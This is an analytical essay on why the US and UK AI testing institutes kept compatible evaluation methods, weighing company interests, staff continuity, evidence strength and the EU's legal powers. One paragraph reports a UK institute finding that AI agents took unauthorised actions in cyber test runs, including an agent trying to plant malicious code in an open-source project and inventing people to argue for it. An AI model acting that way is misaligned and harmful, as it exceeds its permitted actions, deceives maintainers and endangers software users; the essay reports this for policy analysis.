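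Part of this proposal comes close to asking for one set of tests. OpenAI wanted independent auditors to check developers each year, under common standards that would allow "interoperable audits across jurisdictions". It also hoped that the "network of AI safety institutes" would help governments develop shared methods. The Network had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier, but OpenAI evidently didn't think the group's purpose had changed. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes the US institute as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump", which treats the two administrations' institutes as one.

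Microsoft was less interested in uniformity. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it announced different projects with each institute. It would work with the Americans on testing systems for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse them, and with the British on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and how people interact with chatbots in sensitive situations. It also promised to support shared methods through the Network. A company mainly trying to avoid duplicate work could have made a single agreement with both.

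Anthropic urged other developers to work with the two institutes but argued that different kinds of testers find different weaknesses. It used specialist government teams alongside public bug bounties. This is a reason to want two institutes with complementary tests, which is closer to how they worked in 2024 than a single method would be.

The companies' support helps explain why the institutes still had models to test. CAISI, the US institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Since the companies took part voluntarily, CAISI could not have done this without their cooperation.

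Developers' interests don't explain the joint tests nearly as well. If American companies had pushed the institutes towards a single test, we would expect more joint reports on their new models, but the institutes have published none since December 2024. The institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 may have pleased American companies by showing that a Chinese rival trailed them, but it didn't save them any duplicated work.

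A company may also have reasons to keep testers away. Ticong notes that weeks before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the UK institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to argue for accepting it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the company's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some of its external cyber evaluations. Nobody has shown that the incident led it to withhold the next model, but a company that worries about dangerous tests has an interest in fewer of them, whatever method the testers use.

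AI companies can also look for testers outside government. The Associated Press reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted private evaluation firms, whose access the AI companies can limit. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn told the AP that this leaves the role of government testing unclear.

### The same people and the same tools

Methods can also last because the people who use them stay. Staff who have spent a year building a test will usually run it again, and new colleagues will learn it from them. If this explanation is right, methods should continue even when the institutes gain nothing from matching each other, and should change when experienced staff leave or the work moves to another agency.

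The US institute changed leaders repeatedly. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal. Neither Collin Burns nor Chris Fall stayed long.

Some senior technical staff stayed. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, joined the US institute in 2024 as its head of AI safety. Transformer reported in July 2026 that he still had that job, more than a year after Lutnick took "safety" out of the institute's name. The Associated Press later reported departures without saying how many people had left or what their jobs were, so we don't know how much experience the institute has lost.

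The assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that directors mattered less than the technical staff. The institutes published it on 23 July, two days after Bennet reported Fall's resignation. Staff who already knew each other and each other's software could continue without waiting for a new director.

If CAISI stopped using Inspect, the UK institute's software, its staff would have to rewrite tests and learn another system, even if the UK institute had closed. Some of what looks like a convention between two governments may therefore be engineers' reluctance to replace software that works.

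The executive order of June 2026 could help separate the two explanations, because it gave cyber testing to the National Security Agency and other agencies. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If the new testers adopted methods compatible with the UK's without having worked at CAISI or inherited its software, staff continuity could not be the reason. If they started from scratch and their methods diverged from the UK's, staff continuity would look more important. The tests are classified, so outsiders can't see which has happened.

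### How strong is the test?

All these explanations predict that the institutes' methods would stay fairly compatible, so the fact that they did is only weak evidence for one explanation over another. To illustrate, suppose we start out equally confident in self-enforcement and parallel politics, and treat them as the only two possibilities. The percentages in the middle columns are invented.

| What we observe | Chance if self-enforcement is right | Chance if parallel politics is right | Our confidence in self-enforcement afterwards |
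|---|---|---|---|
| The methods stay compatible | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| One institute changes a method and the other retrains its staff to match | 60% | 10% | 86% |

The first observation raises our confidence only from 50% to 53%, because it was likely under both explanations. The second would be much stronger evidence, though neither explanation makes it certain.

Nothing the institutes have done publicly clearly fits the second row. The Kimi K3 assessment comes closest. It combined a British simulation with American scoring, so each institute accepted part of the other's approach to get a common result. Parallel politics explains why both wanted to test the model, and American power might explain the American scoring, but coordination explains the two-way exchange better than either. But this was only one assessment, and there is no sign that either institute gave up its own methods afterwards.

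The choice of countries also makes the test easy to pass. The British and American governments have long shared intelligence, so they had more reason to trust each other than most pairs do. Continued cooperation between the US and Kenya, or between Japan and South Korea, would be better evidence of whether a common method can last without an old alliance to support it.

The period is also short, with less than two years between Kyle's announcement and the latest events in November 2026. The Network's common guide was only four months old by that November, and an institute that had just helped write it had little reason to abandon it.

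Nobody can observe what would have happened if the governments had kept the old names, or if one institute had closed while the other carried on. The lack of these comparisons matters most for tests that each country wanted anyway.

Whether cooperation lasted also depends on what we count. The new names could be taken as evidence that it broke down in 2025. The institutes' methods were compatible a year later, but the US institute had largely stopped contributing published results by the summer of 2026. The theory predicted that names would change before methods, but its supporters could too easily classify whatever changed as a name and whatever survived as a method, because "safety", for example, could count as either.

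### A member with legal powers

The European Union is a partial comparison because it belongs to the same Network but can require testing by law. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and fine a company that refuses, whereas the UK institute can only request access.

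A European politician would also find it harder to redirect this work, because removing a duty from the AI Act requires new legislation. Kyle changed the UK institute's mandate in a speech, and Lutnick changed the American one in a press release. The EU can be slow to agree even on a text with no legal force. Before it endorsed the Paris declaration, its member states held a written procedure in which every delegation voted in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

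A lack of legal backing can't be enough to explain why the US missed the February 2025 exercise. The UK's institute also lacked it, but the UK helped to lead that exercise and later coordinated the whole Network. The EU, which had legal backing, took part too, but if cooperation needed that backing to survive political change, the EU should have been a more reliable member than the UK as well as the US.

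The law also doesn't require the Commission to use the Network's methods. The Commission would still have to supervise developers if the Network closed, but its use of a common protocol with Japan or Canada is as voluntary as the UK's. The law could even make it harder for the Commission to use the same methods as its partners. A company facing a fine may challenge the test in court, so the Commission might insist on a method it can defend there, even if its partners prefer another.

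The legal difference would matter most in a dispute over access. When the White House asked companies to withhold models from the UK institute, British ministers had no legal power to require access. The Commission could demand access to a model that a company offers in Europe, but an American developer might respond by delaying its European release or keeping the model in the US.
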